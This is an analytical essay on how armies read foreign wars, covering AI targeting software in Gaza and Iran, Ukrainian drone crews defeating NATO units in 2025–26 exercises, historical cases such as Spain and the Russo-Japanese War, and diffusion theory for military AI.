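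There is also little sign that the Americans copied Israel. Moore said that "October 7th everything changed" for Central Command, but she meant that attacks by Iranian-backed groups had given it more targets. Her staff had been practising with Maven for a year by then. The war in Ukraine probably shaped Maven more than any other foreign war. The United States supplied a basic version there in 2022, and the commander of the 18th Airborne Corps called the war "our laboratory". Israel may even have taken ideas from the United States. Yossi Sariel, who led the AI drive in Unit 8200, spent a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington and wrote a book there about combining human and machine intelligence.

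Israel was the first to use targeting software at scale, publicly using it to keep a long bombing campaign supplied with targets more than two years before the United States did. Gaza was therefore a useful signal of what happens when an army uses such systems heavily, although it came too late to reveal that they existed.

### How analysts read Gaza

Much of the writing about the Israeli systems concerned law and ethics. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them risked violating the laws of war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international-law site Opinio Juris, compared the journalists' account with the army's. A December 2023 *Guardian* article, carried by OODA Loop, described some of the army's earlier statements about its AI as "little-noticed".

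Military readers did not ignore the subject, however. *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (Antebi, 2022), by an Israeli air force reservist and researcher, drew lessons from the 2021 war for a French air force journal with a print run of only 500 copies. Israeli intelligence briefed an American policy institute on its AI in 2021. A Lithuanian military journal later published *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, which explains how the Israeli tools changed each stage of military decision-making. About 14 months into the war that began in 2023, Feldstein told the *Post* that Gaza was "a forerunner of a broader shift" in how countries fight. A year earlier, the headline of OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) had included experts' warning that this was "just the start".

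These predictions were right about the direction but gave no date or quantity, so nobody can say how much Feldstein or the other experts expected to change, or how soon. It is fairer to say that analysts rarely turned what they saw in Gaza into forecasts others could check than to say they overlooked it.

The legal debate produced some of the most useful evidence for forecasters. Critics asked how long a person spent on each target and how many sources the army required, and journalists found at least partial answers. The technology's enthusiasts mostly cited targets per day. The American debate in 2026 divided along similar lines. CSIS wrote of "a revolution in military intelligence and targeting", while Klare and O'Connor focused largely on Minab and on how little time people had to check the software's proposals. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that critics quickly drew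 parallels with Gaza.

By the spring of 2024, a forecaster could have used Gaza to predict that a great power with software that proposes targets would strike hundreds of them a day for weeks, give reviewers little time, and still struggle to turn the strikes into victory. The first prediction came true in Iran. The second is plausible but unproven while the Pentagon withholds its inquiry into Minab. The third also came true, but it had little to do with AI. Davies's *Operation Guardian of the Walls*, a King's College London study of the 2021 war, had already described how Hamas adapted to get around Israel's superior airpower, and the United States had failed to win in Vietnam despite overwhelming firepower.

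## A 2026 exercise in Germany: does Ukraine's experience carry over to other armies?

The United States already had targeting software when Israel used its own in Gaza, but it had far less experience with small drones. In the spring of 2026, the US Army sent an armoured brigade into an exercise against Ukrainians who had been using small drones in combat.

### Two weeks at Hohenfels

Combined Resolve 26-07 ran from 9 April to 10 May at Hohenfels, an American training area in Bavaria, according to Meduza (2026). About 3,500 Americans took part, most of them from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, which fights with Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry vehicles. Their opponent was an American battalion based at Hohenfels that plays the enemy for visiting units. The battalion had formed a drone company in December, according to Wharton's *Eerie Company* (2026). For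 this exercise, crews from Nemesis, a regiment of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, joined the battalion.

James Andreasen, an Apache helicopter pilot who had spent six months with the American assistance command for Ukraine, coordinated the Ukrainians' visit. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) writes that the Ukrainians spotted moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised. Simulated strikes then eliminated the whole brigade, and controllers had to put vehicles back into the scenario to keep the training going.

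The brigade had the Army's standard jamming and counter-drone equipment, but it was not one of the units that test the newest gear. Some of its drone pilots were barely ready. The War Department's *Drone Lesson* (2026), a captioned photograph, shows a soldier from the brigade on a pilot validation course on 15 April, a week before the main fight.

Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the brigade, thought the press had made the defeat sound too simple. In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*, he describes hiding Bradleys under heavy trees and leaving the roads for steep gullies where Nemesis would not expect them. The enemy still found his company, and he lost tanks and Bradleys. But he writes that the other side needed soldiers on the ground to exploit what its drones saw, and that the skies cleared of drones when his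 troops went after the drone crews. Watson has reason to defend his soldiers, but an Army official also told reporters that the Americans steadily got better at dispersing, hiding and jamming.

The accounts differ on what the Americans were trying to do. Andreasen describes an armoured force attempting to attack. Watson's company spent the first days preparing a defence and began attacking on the sixth day, when the Ukrainians switched to flying for the Americans. Other companies may have attacked earlier. But if the whole brigade followed the same timetable as Watson's company, it suffered most of its losses to Nemesis while moving into position and defending, which would make the exercise weaker evidence that drones can stop an armoured attack.

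### What a simulated kill is worth

The drones carried no live munitions. According to The Daily Wire, a drone usually scored by hovering over a vehicle or coming close enough for an observer to award a kill. The Ukrainians therefore had to find vehicles among real woods and hills, but they didn't have to destroy them. In Ukraine most FPV missions fail, so a crew uses up several drones for every hit. A drone that scores by hovering can presumably also fly on to the next vehicle, whereas a real FPV destroys itself. The exercise probably overstated how quickly a small team could wreck a brigade, and it gave little idea of how many drones that would take.

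Returning vehicles to play also makes any kill count hard to interpret, since the Ukrainians could "destroy" the same tank several times. The training area was also small, 14 by 27 kilometres by Watson's account, with a single gate. Ukrainian reconnaissance drones were already overhead as his company filed through it. A real attacker would have more choice about where to enter.

Other conditions favoured the Americans. Andreasen writes that the Ukrainians got their results despite artificial limits on what they could do, and the Americans could learn from losses that would have killed them in a war.

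Reporters described tanks, drones and jammers, but not how much artillery or air power the brigade could call on. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because an American brigade would expect to fight with both. The Army's next big exercise at Hohenfels, Saber Junction 26, added simulated long-range artillery to the drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that about 5,500 troops from 11 nations, including Ukraine, were taking part. But the main American unit in Saber Junction was a parachute brigade, so the exercise did not repeat the armoured fight.

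Andreasen says the organisers expected the American force to lose badly and thought the Army needed a wake-up call. He hoped the losses would speed up the supply of drones and training. People who want to give a warning tend to choose conditions that make it clear, though this doesn't mean anyone rigged the outcome.

### Estonia and Sweden

Ukrainian drone crews had already beaten NATO troops in Estonia in May 2025, during Hedgehog, an exercise with more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises* describes a battle group of several thousand, including troops from a British brigade and an Estonian division, attempting a mechanised attack. Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal, who runs the Estonian forces' drone programme, said the aim was to stress and overload the units as quickly as possible. According to UAS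 Vision, the side opposing the battle group neutralised the equivalent of two battalions in a day, before those troops could reach the drone operators.

The detailed numbers are less certain. Particle News, a news aggregator, traces them to participants' testimony, in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, that about ten Ukrainians "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made some 30 strikes in half a day. Seventeen vehicles is roughly a company's worth, so "two battalions" must either have been a judgment about which units could still fight or have included the work of other crews.

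At a 2026 exercise in Sweden, 17 Ukrainians did so much simulated damage that the hosts had to restart part of the exercise three times, according to one of the Ukrainian operators cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operators completely wrecked NATO drill scenario, Politico reports* (2026).

The three exercises agree, but each matched some of the world's most experienced drone crews against troops who had rarely, if ever, faced such opponents. The results show that NATO armies were not ready in 2025 and 2026, but they are weak evidence of how those armies would do after a year of preparation. The Army official also said, without giving figures, that newer mobile brigades, with the latest equipment and tactics, had fared much better in similar exercises. If so, some of the gap can be closed quickly.

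### The case that Ukraine is a special case

Two months before the exercise, Salinas and LeVay (2026) argued in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that drones look decisive in Ukraine because Russia has fought badly. They drew on the historian Jeremy Black, who wrote that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this view, knights dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman state that had trained and paid massed infantry was gone. When the Swiss trained disciplined pikemen, infantry beat knights again without any new weapon.

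They argue that Russia's army left a similar gap for drones to fill. It drove on Kyiv without infantry to protect its tanks, outran its supplies and never won control of the air. It then dug in, and drones flourished over the trenches. In their view, an army that kept moving would overrun the drone crews or bomb their launch sites, and drones would remain "dangerous but limited". The two writers, who had called drones revolutionary in 2025, add that Western analysts may have judged Russia too harshly by a standard that favours manoeuvre and low casualties.

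Their account does less to explain why Ukraine's army also failed to break through in the summer of 2023. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, offers a better explanation in *Foreign Affairs*. Both armies lost many of their best armoured units early in the war and neither controls the air, so both have had to attack through minefields with small groups of infantry. Cheap, short-range drones suit that kind of fighting. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* adds that when a front stays put for years, each side can cover every approach with drones, but a defender surprised on a new axis could not have tens of thousands waiting there.

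Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, argues the reverse, that drones froze the front. If he is right, critics can't dismiss the drones' effectiveness as a product of the frozen front. The early history supports the critics, since Russia's advance on Kyiv collapsed before either army had many FPV drones. But that doesn't show that the front would move again if both armies were better trained.

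Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe make a different case in *Drones Won't Save Us*, a late 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They accept that the war has exposed how vulnerable massed armour is, but they object to copying how the two sides have responded. Russia wins ground by wearing its enemy down with artillery, which small drones have made more precise. The American army relies on aircraft to weaken the enemy and on armour to strike its flanks, so they want it to buy jammers, means of deception and air defences against drones, and to get its tanks moving again.

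That advice about defences is sensible, but an army may need its own drones to follow it. Axe reported in *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (October 2026) that Ukrainian armour could move again when friendly drones escorted it.

### Which objections the exercise answers

Andreasen had often heard senior American leaders say that their forces would "fight differently" from Ukraine's. He replies that an army has to demonstrate its skill at manoeuvre, and that the brigade at Hohenfels failed to. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, is more concerned with speed. Curtis Buzzard, a retired lieutenant general, led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there. He grants that Western armies have watched the war closely, through attachés, liaison officers and teams set up to collect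 lessons. But like Brent Sterling, he does not think that watching a war is the same as learning from it. He wants armies to repeat the cycle of making and testing changes faster than their enemies do.

Neither man is neutral, as both worked alongside the Ukrainians for months or years. The Army may also lean towards their view out of self-interest. Mitchell suspects that it is becoming infatuated with tactical drones because, with tanks looking obsolete, drones help it argue for its share of the budget. DePuy similarly used the 1973 war to argue for the Army's budget, though he was right about some things.

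The exercise counts most against the claim that drones succeed only against incompetent armies. A trained American brigade with standard equipment lost badly at first. But it improved within two weeks, as Salinas and LeVay would expect of a good army. Its problem seems to have been lack of preparation, which is easier to fix than the deep institutional decay they see in Russia.

The exercise weakens the argument about the static front but doesn't refute it. Nemesis had neither trenches nor years of preparation at Hohenfels, and it found vehicles partly because they were moving. But an exercise over a few hundred square kilometres can't show whether drone crews could keep up with an armoured force that broke through and kept advancing.

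The Hohenfels exercise barely tested the objection about air power, which is the critics' best remaining point. The limited evidence is mixed. Watson's remark that the sky cleared when his soldiers hunted the drone crews suggests that an army able to reach those crews could reduce the threat, and aircraft might reach many more. But the crews are small, numerous and easy to hide. The Daily Wire reports that the United States, despite all its bombing of Iran in 2026, struggled to stop Iranian drones that killed soldiers and destroyed aircraft. Those were long-range drones rather than FPVs, so the comparison is loose, but it should make an army cautious about expecting air superiority to solve the problem.

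The general answer "we fight differently" may be true, but like the British attaché's warning about Spain in 1938, it doesn't specify which result would change or why. Salinas and LeVay make a better argument, because an exercise with full air support could prove it wrong.

### The Pacific

An armoured battle in Bavaria has little bearing on a war in the western Pacific, where Bronk expects air and naval forces to dominate. The more relevant evidence comes from the Black Sea. At an event recorded in CSIS's *Conflict in Focus* (2025), Rear Admiral Mike Mattis said that Russia's fleet there had lost 40 per cent of its strength to naval drones, long-range strikes and other attacks, although Ukraine had no real navy. The defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn agreed that crewless boats are very good at denying an enemy the use of narrow waters, but she expected them to be less effective over longer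 distances because an attacker can't mass as many.

Distance is therefore a sound reason to discount part of Ukraine's experience. An FPV drone is no use in the middle of an ocean, though it could matter greatly to troops landing on a beach or defending one. The United States also does not control which lessons its opponents adopt. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how quickly Chinese analysts identify innovations from the war and how China's army turns them into training, purchases and new units.

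### How much of it was AI

AI probably contributed little to the result at Hohenfels. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Andreasen calls the lesson organisational and lists what the Ukrainians brought: constant reconnaissance, specialised strike and jamming crews, the Delta information system, direct contact between crews, and permission to attack without asking a distant headquarters.

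When a Ukrainian crew finds a vehicle, it adds a record to Delta's shared map with the position, the time, a picture and the name of whoever reported it. Any strike crew nearby can see the record and ask whether the vehicle is still there. An American crew may have to read out the position and send a screenshot to a staff officer, who enters the target in one system before someone retypes it into the artillery's system. Andreasen writes that the American crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information moved too slowly to be useful.

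Delta's users have an AI program called Avengers, which scans many drone videos at once and flags probable vehicles for a person to check. Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the footage, in about 2.2 seconds each, but the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how often it flags something else by mistake. Avengers may have shortened the search at Hohenfels, although a person can also spot a column of tanks trailing dust without AI.

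Onboard guidance could hardly have helped, because a drone only had to get close to a vehicle to score. Andreasen also reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the final attack by hand, because they destroy more targets that way.

The organisers could measure how much Avengers contributes by running the same fight with and without it. The program would probably matter more in a larger battle, because a few people can watch the drone feeds from one training area but not from a 1,200-kilometre front.

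## What the cases share and where they differ

The US Army has had only months to respond to the exercise at Hohenfels, but the older cases have had time to play out. The last column of this table shows where each signal failed on the way from event to record, interpretation, acceptance and a changed forecast or budget.

| Case | What was visible | Who saw it | How they read it | What followed | Where the signal failed |
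|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1936–39 | Tanks failing without support; effective low-flying attack; bombed towns | Attachés and intelligence officers; German, Italian and Soviet forces | Britain and France: guns beat tanks, and bombers destroy cities | Germany beat France in 1940 with massed tanks and air support | Interpretation (tanks, bombing); acceptance (low-flying attack, Soviet tank reports) |
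| Arab–Israeli War, 1973 | Missiles hitting tanks and aircraft | US Army teams, with Israeli help | The Army: a preview of war in Germany. Some commentators: the end of the tank | New US Army manuals in 1976 and 1982 | Interpretation, in the public debate |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Drones destroying guns and air defences | Anyone who watched Azerbaijan's videos | A revolution, or ordinary air power against weak defences | The TB2 soon struggled over Ukraine, while much smaller drones thrived | Recording (videos showed only hits) |
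| Libya, 2020–21 | Kargu-2 wreckage | UN experts, mostly from a distance | The first killing by an autonomous weapon | No confirmation | Recording |
| Ukraine, 2022–26 | Drones doing most of the damage, few of them with AI | Crews, manufacturers, foreign researchers | AI multiplies hits, or AI is unfinished | AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, but pilots still flew most drones | Recording (no published trials of hit rates) |
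| Gaza and Iran, 2021–26 | Software proposing targets; daily target counts | The armies themselves; journalists, through insiders | A leap in speed, or a danger to civilians | The US struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days | Recording (no accuracy figures); forecast (few checkable predictions) |
| Germany, 2026 | Ukrainian drone crews "destroying" a US brigade | Both sides in the exercise, then the press | A wake-up call, or a special case | Too early to say | Too early to say |

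Good reports from Spain reached London, Paris and Moscow, and officials there misread or rejected them. In the cases that involve AI, the problem mostly starts earlier, because outsiders have no good record of what the software did. Timing explains part of this difference. Historians have had more than eighty years to find out what happened to the reports from Spain, and it may take decades to learn whether a ministry ignored a sound report from Ukraine. But later research can't recover measurements that nobody took.

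### Seven explanations for misreading

A factor that causes armies to misread wars should appear more often in the cases they misread than in the cases they read correctly, but several of the usual explanations cite factors that do not.

Poor intelligence collection explains the Libya case almost by itself, and much of the doubt about hit rates in Ukraine and accuracy in Gaza. It explains little of what went wrong in assessing the tanks used in Spain, because British officers correctly reported why those tanks had failed.

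Readers who called a war a special case were wrong about low-flying attack in Spain and right about the TB2, which ran into trouble once it met organised defences. It is hard to judge in advance whether a war's differences matter, even when the reader says exactly what they are. Overt Defense's *Why is it so Hard to Learn from Wars?*, an editorial on a defence news site, draws on an essay by the historian William C. Fuller Jr. (not the J. F. C. Fuller who visited Spain), who calls the habit of treating wars as special cases the fallacy of the "significant exception". One example is the German military writer Friedrich von Bernhardi, who set aside the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 because a European war would differ so much in scale and geography. His reasons were specific enough for a critic to dispute, but he still expected a short war of manoeuvre, and the western front settled into years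 of trench fighting.

Blaming a battlefield result on poor skill has been right more often than one might expect. Tanks did badly with half-trained crews in Spain and well with trained crews in 1940, and the poor training of Armenia's air-defence crews did help the TB2 succeed. A Modern War Institute article on the lessons of 1904–05 calls it "discomforting" that some writers blame Russia's tank losses in Ukraine mainly on tactics. The Spanish case makes this less worrying, because the people who blamed tactics there were right about the tank. The explanation looks weakest at Hohenfels, where drones beat a trained brigade, though the brigade had not been trained for drones.

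Military services protect their budgets and doctrines in almost every case, including the one that went well. The RAF discounted evidence that weakened the case for its bombers, and the US Army embraced evidence from 1973 that supported the weapons it wanted to buy. A service's interests therefore help predict which lessons it will adopt, but they don't show whether those lessons are right.

Political punishment for honest reporting did enormous damage where it occurred, as when Stalin's purges discredited the advice of Soviet tank officers. Among the seven cases, it was clearly present only in Spain, where it affected the Soviet Union and, less brutally, Italy, whose officers had what one historian quoted by Rehman calls a "systematic incapacity for realistic self-assessment". It may be more common, because officers who keep quiet leave few documents. Historians tend to discover such pressure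 after a government falls or opens its archives, and neither has happened in Russia or Azerbaijan since their recent wars.

Secrecy or propaganda affected every case except perhaps the exercise, and even in 1973 the CIA's tank figures stayed classified. The effect depends on what a government wants at the time. The Israeli army boasted about its targeting software in 2021 and played it down in 2024, so a reader who trusted both statements would have overestimated the software the first time and underestimated it the second. Since secrecy was nearly universal, it can't explain by itself why some readers did better than others. Access explains more of the difference, as the Americans had plenty of it in Israel in 1973, while the UN's experts could barely enter Libya.

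Some lessons go out of date before anyone can use them. Bolton and Nagl write that Russia copied Ukraine's drone innovations and outpaced some of them. Their article covers the fighting of 2024 but mentions the American campaign against Iran, so it reached readers at least a year after the events it covers. The exercise in Germany ended in May 2026, and the public learned of the result in August, when the *Wall Street Journal* described it, according to Gökmen (2026) in *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise*. A three-month delay matters a great deal for a hit rate or a jamming frequency, but much less for a general finding, such as that cheap observation from the air makes movement dangerous. That finding held in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and still held at Hohenfels.

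### A check from outside: the Russo-Japanese War

The Russo-Japanese War is a good test of these explanations because intelligence collection was excellent. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, in February 1904 and drove Russia's armies back over the following year. The fighting involved trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and fast-firing artillery. At Nanshan, a ring of hills about a mile across, Japanese infantry charged nine times and lost nearly 5,000 men. The historian Rob Citino, writing for HistoryNet, puts Japan's losses in the siege of Port Arthur at 90,000 men, including those lost to disease.

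Every great power sent observers. Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, studied what became of their reports in his 2006 chapter "Military History and the Pathology of Lessons Learned", which the Modern War Institute article summarises. In his account, the observers identified nearly every tactical lesson that mattered in 1914, published their findings and often lobbied for change, but their armies mostly carried on as before. Bailey calls this a "pathology" because he thinks politics, social attitudes, military orthodoxy and wishful thinking systematically distorted the lessons.

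His clearest example is indirect fire, in which gunners fire from behind cover at targets they can't see. Younger British officers wanted to adopt it after seeing reports from Manchuria, and senior officers, including Colonel John Headlam, prevented it. In August 1914, at the battle of Le Cateau in France, Headlam commanded the artillery of a British division and placed his guns in the open, 50 to 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders moved their guns behind cover, and he ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment the British had lost the battle. Headlam later wrote the official-sounding *History of the Royal Artillery* for the period, which says indirect fire had been impractical before 1914. (He also helped to modernise British artillery methods in 1915, so he could learn from his own war.)

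Observers of the Russo-Japanese War saw different parts of it. General Ian Hamilton, who had once run the British Army's School of Musketry, watched the Japanese from a sector far from Port Arthur, where machine guns and artillery stopped infantry at the barbed wire. Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* quotes the historian Philip Towle, who found that the British tried harder to learn from this war than from any other foreign war, but that each observer tended to draw lessons that suited "his own belief and the interests of his regiment or corps". Wenger's *Lessons Not Learned*, a summary published by the Austrian armed forces, also finds that the many analysts on both sides of the front failed to draw the necessary conclusions.

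Citino argues that this story is unfair to the generals, because their staffs knew all about the firepower and the casualties but also knew that Japan had won. A diligent European officer in 1910 would have noticed that the winning army was the one that kept attacking and could bear its losses, and on that evidence would have resolved to be equally determined.

Both historians can be right, because they are discussing different lessons. Observers judged whether attacking "works" by who had won, which depended on many things besides the attacks. Bailey notes that Japanese assaults succeeded only where Russian morale gave way, and that by the end of the war Japanese infantry had adopted tactics closer to those of 1917 than of 1914. The danger to guns in the open came from what shells do to exposed crews, regardless of who won, and it was as real at Le Cateau as in Manchuria. Similarly, the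 thickness of a T-26's armour was a better guide to the future than the Republic's defeats.

William Fuller's essay describes two groups of theorists before 1914. One believed that war followed general laws and saw the Japanese charges in the Russo-Japanese War as more proof that high morale beats firepower, an error Fuller calls "linear projection". The other, which included Bernhardi, believed that every war was unique and found little to learn from this one. Both groups forecast much the same thing, a short war won by attacking, despite their opposite reasoning, which suggests that they settled on the forecast before they reasoned about the evidence.

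A better understanding of the war might have saved fewer lives than Bailey implies. The historian Michael Howard, whom the Modern War Institute article also quotes, blamed the worst losses of the First World War on inexperience and the difficulty of coordinating fire with movement on such a scale. Even an army that knows what to do can need years to develop the ability.

### Large wars, small wars and familiar wars

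Japan's wars offer a rare test of whether outsiders read a result differently depending on who is fighting. Japan beat China in 1894–95, but according to Citino, Western analysts thought that a war between two Asian states was little guide to Japan's military skill. Ten years later Japan fought a European empire, and all the great powers watched. Japan's forces had developed in the meantime, but the obvious difference was the opponent, so analysts apparently discounted the first war because China had lost it.

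The number of soldiers involved seems to matter much less. In Modern War Institute's *Lessons Never Learned*, the historian Brian Linn compares how American military journals covered the Russo-Japanese War with how they covered the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, in which perhaps 1.5 million men took part as Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro fought the Ottoman Empire and then one another. The US Army sent Lieutenant Sherman Miles to the Balkans, and his reports clearly described the losses from attacking trenches and the importance of indirect fire and aircraft. The War Department never published them, although it had published the reports from the Russo-Japanese War in 1907 and distributed them through the Army's schools. The main journal's articles on the Balkans came from a supply officer who relied on newspapers and foreign periodicals.

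Linn gives several reasons. The Army was busy with a crisis on the Mexican border, its officers had just been through a decade of reorganisation, and nothing in the Balkans seemed to require immediate action. Editors also used the wars to confirm what they already thought. The *Infantry Journal* praised how fast Bulgaria had mobilised, because it had long complained that America was unprepared. The *Cavalry Journal*, whose branch was being called obsolete, cited the wars as evidence that cavalry still mattered.

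Whether a war resembles the one observers expect to fight predicts their attention better than its size does. In 1912 American officers expected to fight Mexico, and in 1973 they expected to fight a Soviet-equipped army in Germany. When a foreign war bore on a problem they already had, they could learn from it quickly. American officers who studied the fall of Port Arthur took barely a year to conclude that the US Navy's planned base at Subic Bay in the Philippines was indefensible, and American planning soon changed.

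Similarity doesn't guarantee a sound reading, though, as the RAF showed with the evidence about German aircraft in Spain. A war can also attract attention without it. Nagorno-Karabakh was a small war between countries that few Western planners expected to resemble, but it drew intense interest because the videos were dramatic and free. Similarity seems to help bring a war to analysts' attention, and a service's interests then do much to determine which parts of it they treat as important.

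One successful case can't prove this, since the US Army might have studied the 1973 war just because it had a friendly host or was looking for a new purpose.

### What Sterling and Mahnken found

An organisation's existing preferences, the most persistent problem that Brent Sterling identifies in *Other People's Wars*, also appear throughout the table. Sterling's other problems fit the older cases better than the newer ones, except for the failure to establish what happened, which was a nuisance in the Crimea but is the central difficulty with AI. Sterling offers "no easy remedies", as Yang reports, but wants armies to build complete and objective histories of events and circulate the findings widely, so that more people can challenge them.

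Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy, judges the observers more favourably. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) reviews his *Uncovering Ways of War*, a study of how American intelligence tracked military innovation in Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941. Mahnken found a mixed record with real successes, achieved with little money and few people, whereas earlier writers had mostly called that intelligence ineffective. Reports on the German and British armies helped shape the organisation of American tank forces. American observers also watched Japanese troops land in China, in the sort of foreign war that observers supposedly ignore, and what they saw influenced the design of American landing craft.

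Intelligence agencies were more likely to track established weapons than to search for new ones. They noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war more readily than ideas untested in combat. They also found it easier to spot an innovation when their own services were working on something similar. Access again made a large difference. Good attachés and friendly German officers gave the Americans some of Germany's most closely guarded secrets, while Japanese secrecy and American preconceptions left them badly informed about Japan.

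Mahnken's findings complicate the claim that outsiders give too little weight to the wars of smaller powers. If agencies pay most attention to weapons that have proved themselves in combat, a foreign war should make them notice a technology, and the worst neglect should come before its first use. The TB2 fits this quite well, since few people outside the region discussed it much before 2020, when discussion became widespread. Mahnken's third finding, about familiar work, fits the drones of 1973 less well, because the Americans had flown many drones over Vietnam and still attached little importance to Israel's decoys.

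Research on perception helps to explain why the same reports lead to different conclusions. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that leaders tend to interpret information to fit what they already believe, even when a neutral observer would find it contradictory. They also reason by analogy, comparing a new event with one they remember. Rehman, who cites studies of the habit by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May and by Yuen Foong Khong, regards it as unavoidable and often useful. People often draw the analogy from their own last failure. When British and French ministers considered intervening in Spain, they thought of their botched intervention in the Russian Civil War. Neville Chamberlain wrote in 1937 that "the Russian business" had shown how impossible it was for democracies to intervene in civil struggles. That memory concerned politics rather than tanks, but it led them to see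 Spain as a trap to avoid, a poor frame of mind for studying a war closely.

### The wars nobody remembers

The way these cases were chosen is a serious objection to comparing them. Historians write about the Spanish Civil War because the Second World War followed, and about the 1973 Arab-Israeli War because the US Army changed afterwards. The other five are included because they involve AI or drones, which are in the news. Cases chosen this way can show how analysts overlook a signal, but not how often they do.

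Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, makes the objection well in War on the Rocks' *Slaughter on the Somme*, where he quotes the historian C. V. Wedgwood: "We know the end before we consider the beginning." Critics of the generals of 1914 point to the trenches around Petersburg in the American Civil War, and to Port Arthur. Cancian replies that the generals also knew that Prussia had beaten Austria in seven weeks in 1866, that the wars of 1870 and 1877 had consisted largely of rapid movement and a few sieges, and that armies had manoeuvred over great distances in Manchuria. To forecast the western front, a general would have had to pick out the exceptions and ignore the usual pattern.

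Historians classify the Balkan Wars differently. Linn treats them as a missed signal because they had the trenches, indirect fire and heavy infantry losses later seen on the western front. Cancian treats them as a false alarm because they were short, mobile and decisive, which made them seem a reasonable model for 1914. Both descriptions of the wars are accurate. A forecaster who relied on them would have expected the firepower of 1914 but underestimated the length of the war, and the forecast would have fit the eastern front, where armies kept moving, better than the western front.

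Other wars that once seemed revolutionary are now rarely cited in the argument. At the battle of Lissa in the Adriatic in 1866, an Austrian ironclad rammed and sank an Italian one. Navies kept fitting rams to their warships for decades but hardly ever sank an enemy with them. The 1991 Gulf War, fought by a great power, had a similar effect on land. Linn writes that the war, and particularly the tank battle of 73 Easting, became the US Army's template for modern warfare in the 1990s. Some enthusiasts claimed that precision weapons and networked forces had made long wars of attrition obsolete. Rehman notes that the war in Ukraine, with its hundreds of miles of trenches, has humbled them.

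Luck adds to the difficulty, because a different result in one battle can reverse the lesson. German paratroopers captured Crete in 1941 with such heavy losses that Germany gave up on large airborne assaults, while the Western Allies saw promise in them. William Fuller suggests that a few skirmishes, or a parachute harness that let men jump with their rifles, might have cut the losses enough to change Germany's conclusion. Mahnken, in *Learning the Lessons of Modern War*, compares officers to surgeons who operate only once or twice in a career, each time on a different patient. With so few battles to learn from, officers can easily mistake a lucky result for a good tactic.

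Stories about famous cases also get tidier over time. Bolton and Nagl say the 1973 war informed the creation of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, but the command opened three months before the war began. Nordlund (2013) sees a related risk in studies that treat the Russo-Japanese War only as a set of unlearned lessons for 1914, because they make the First World War look like its natural conclusion.

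The table has the same problem, but it shows that overreaction is common even in a list chosen partly to illustrate neglect. Observers overrated the bomber after Guernica, the missile after 1973, the TB2 after 2020 and the Kargu-2 after the UN report. The clearest cases of neglect are ground attack and fighter escorts in Spain, and perhaps Israel's drones. The table has slightly more cases of overreaction than of neglect, but false alarms about drones and AI also make news faster than neglected signals do.

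A fairer test would start from a list written before the outcomes were known. A researcher could take every weapon and tactic that writers in military journals called important between, say, 1905 and 1913, follow each for twenty years, and count how many mattered. The list would still omit whatever the journals' editors thought too minor to print, which in 1912 included most of the Balkan Wars.

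## What diffusion theory predicts about military AI

Forecasters have to judge which new weapons will matter without waiting twenty years to find out. Diffusion theory, the study of how innovations spread between armed forces, can help because it covers what an army needs in order to adopt an innovation.

### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in a 2010 book and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). On this theory, an innovation spreads quickly if each unit is cheap and armies can use it without changing much. Commercial parts speed up the spread because companies have their own reasons to make them cheaper and sell them widely. The need to reorganise slows it, especially when the innovation changes what an army sees as its main job or lowers the standing of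 its leaders.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot the battleships' targets. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned it into a floating airfield that could attack by itself. Even after everyone understood the idea, few navies could carry it out, and the Soviet Union failed after decades of trying.

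Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon, so the theory has to be applied to each use separately.

| | Guidance module for a small drone | Decision-support system | Force rebuilt around drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $300 a drone | High to develop, low to copy | Low per drone, high for the whole force |
| Commercial parts | Nearly all | Many, though the data are military | Many |
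| What the army must change | Very little; pilots keep their jobs | Little if it only sorts data, a lot if it takes over planning | Training, supply, promotion and who may order a strike |
| Expected spread | Fast, including to the enemy | Fast for sorting, slow for planning | Slow, especially in leading armies |

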